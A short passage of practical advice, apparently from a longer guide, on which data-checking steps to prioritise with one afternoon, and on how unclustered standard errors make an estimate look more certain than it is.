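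If she has only one afternoon, she should run the script in step 3 and then do step 6. She would leave most of the errors in the table, but she would know roughly how many there are and could correct the estimate for them. But she would not have checked the analysis script, and if its standard errors ignore clustering, even a well-corrected estimate would look far more certain than it is.
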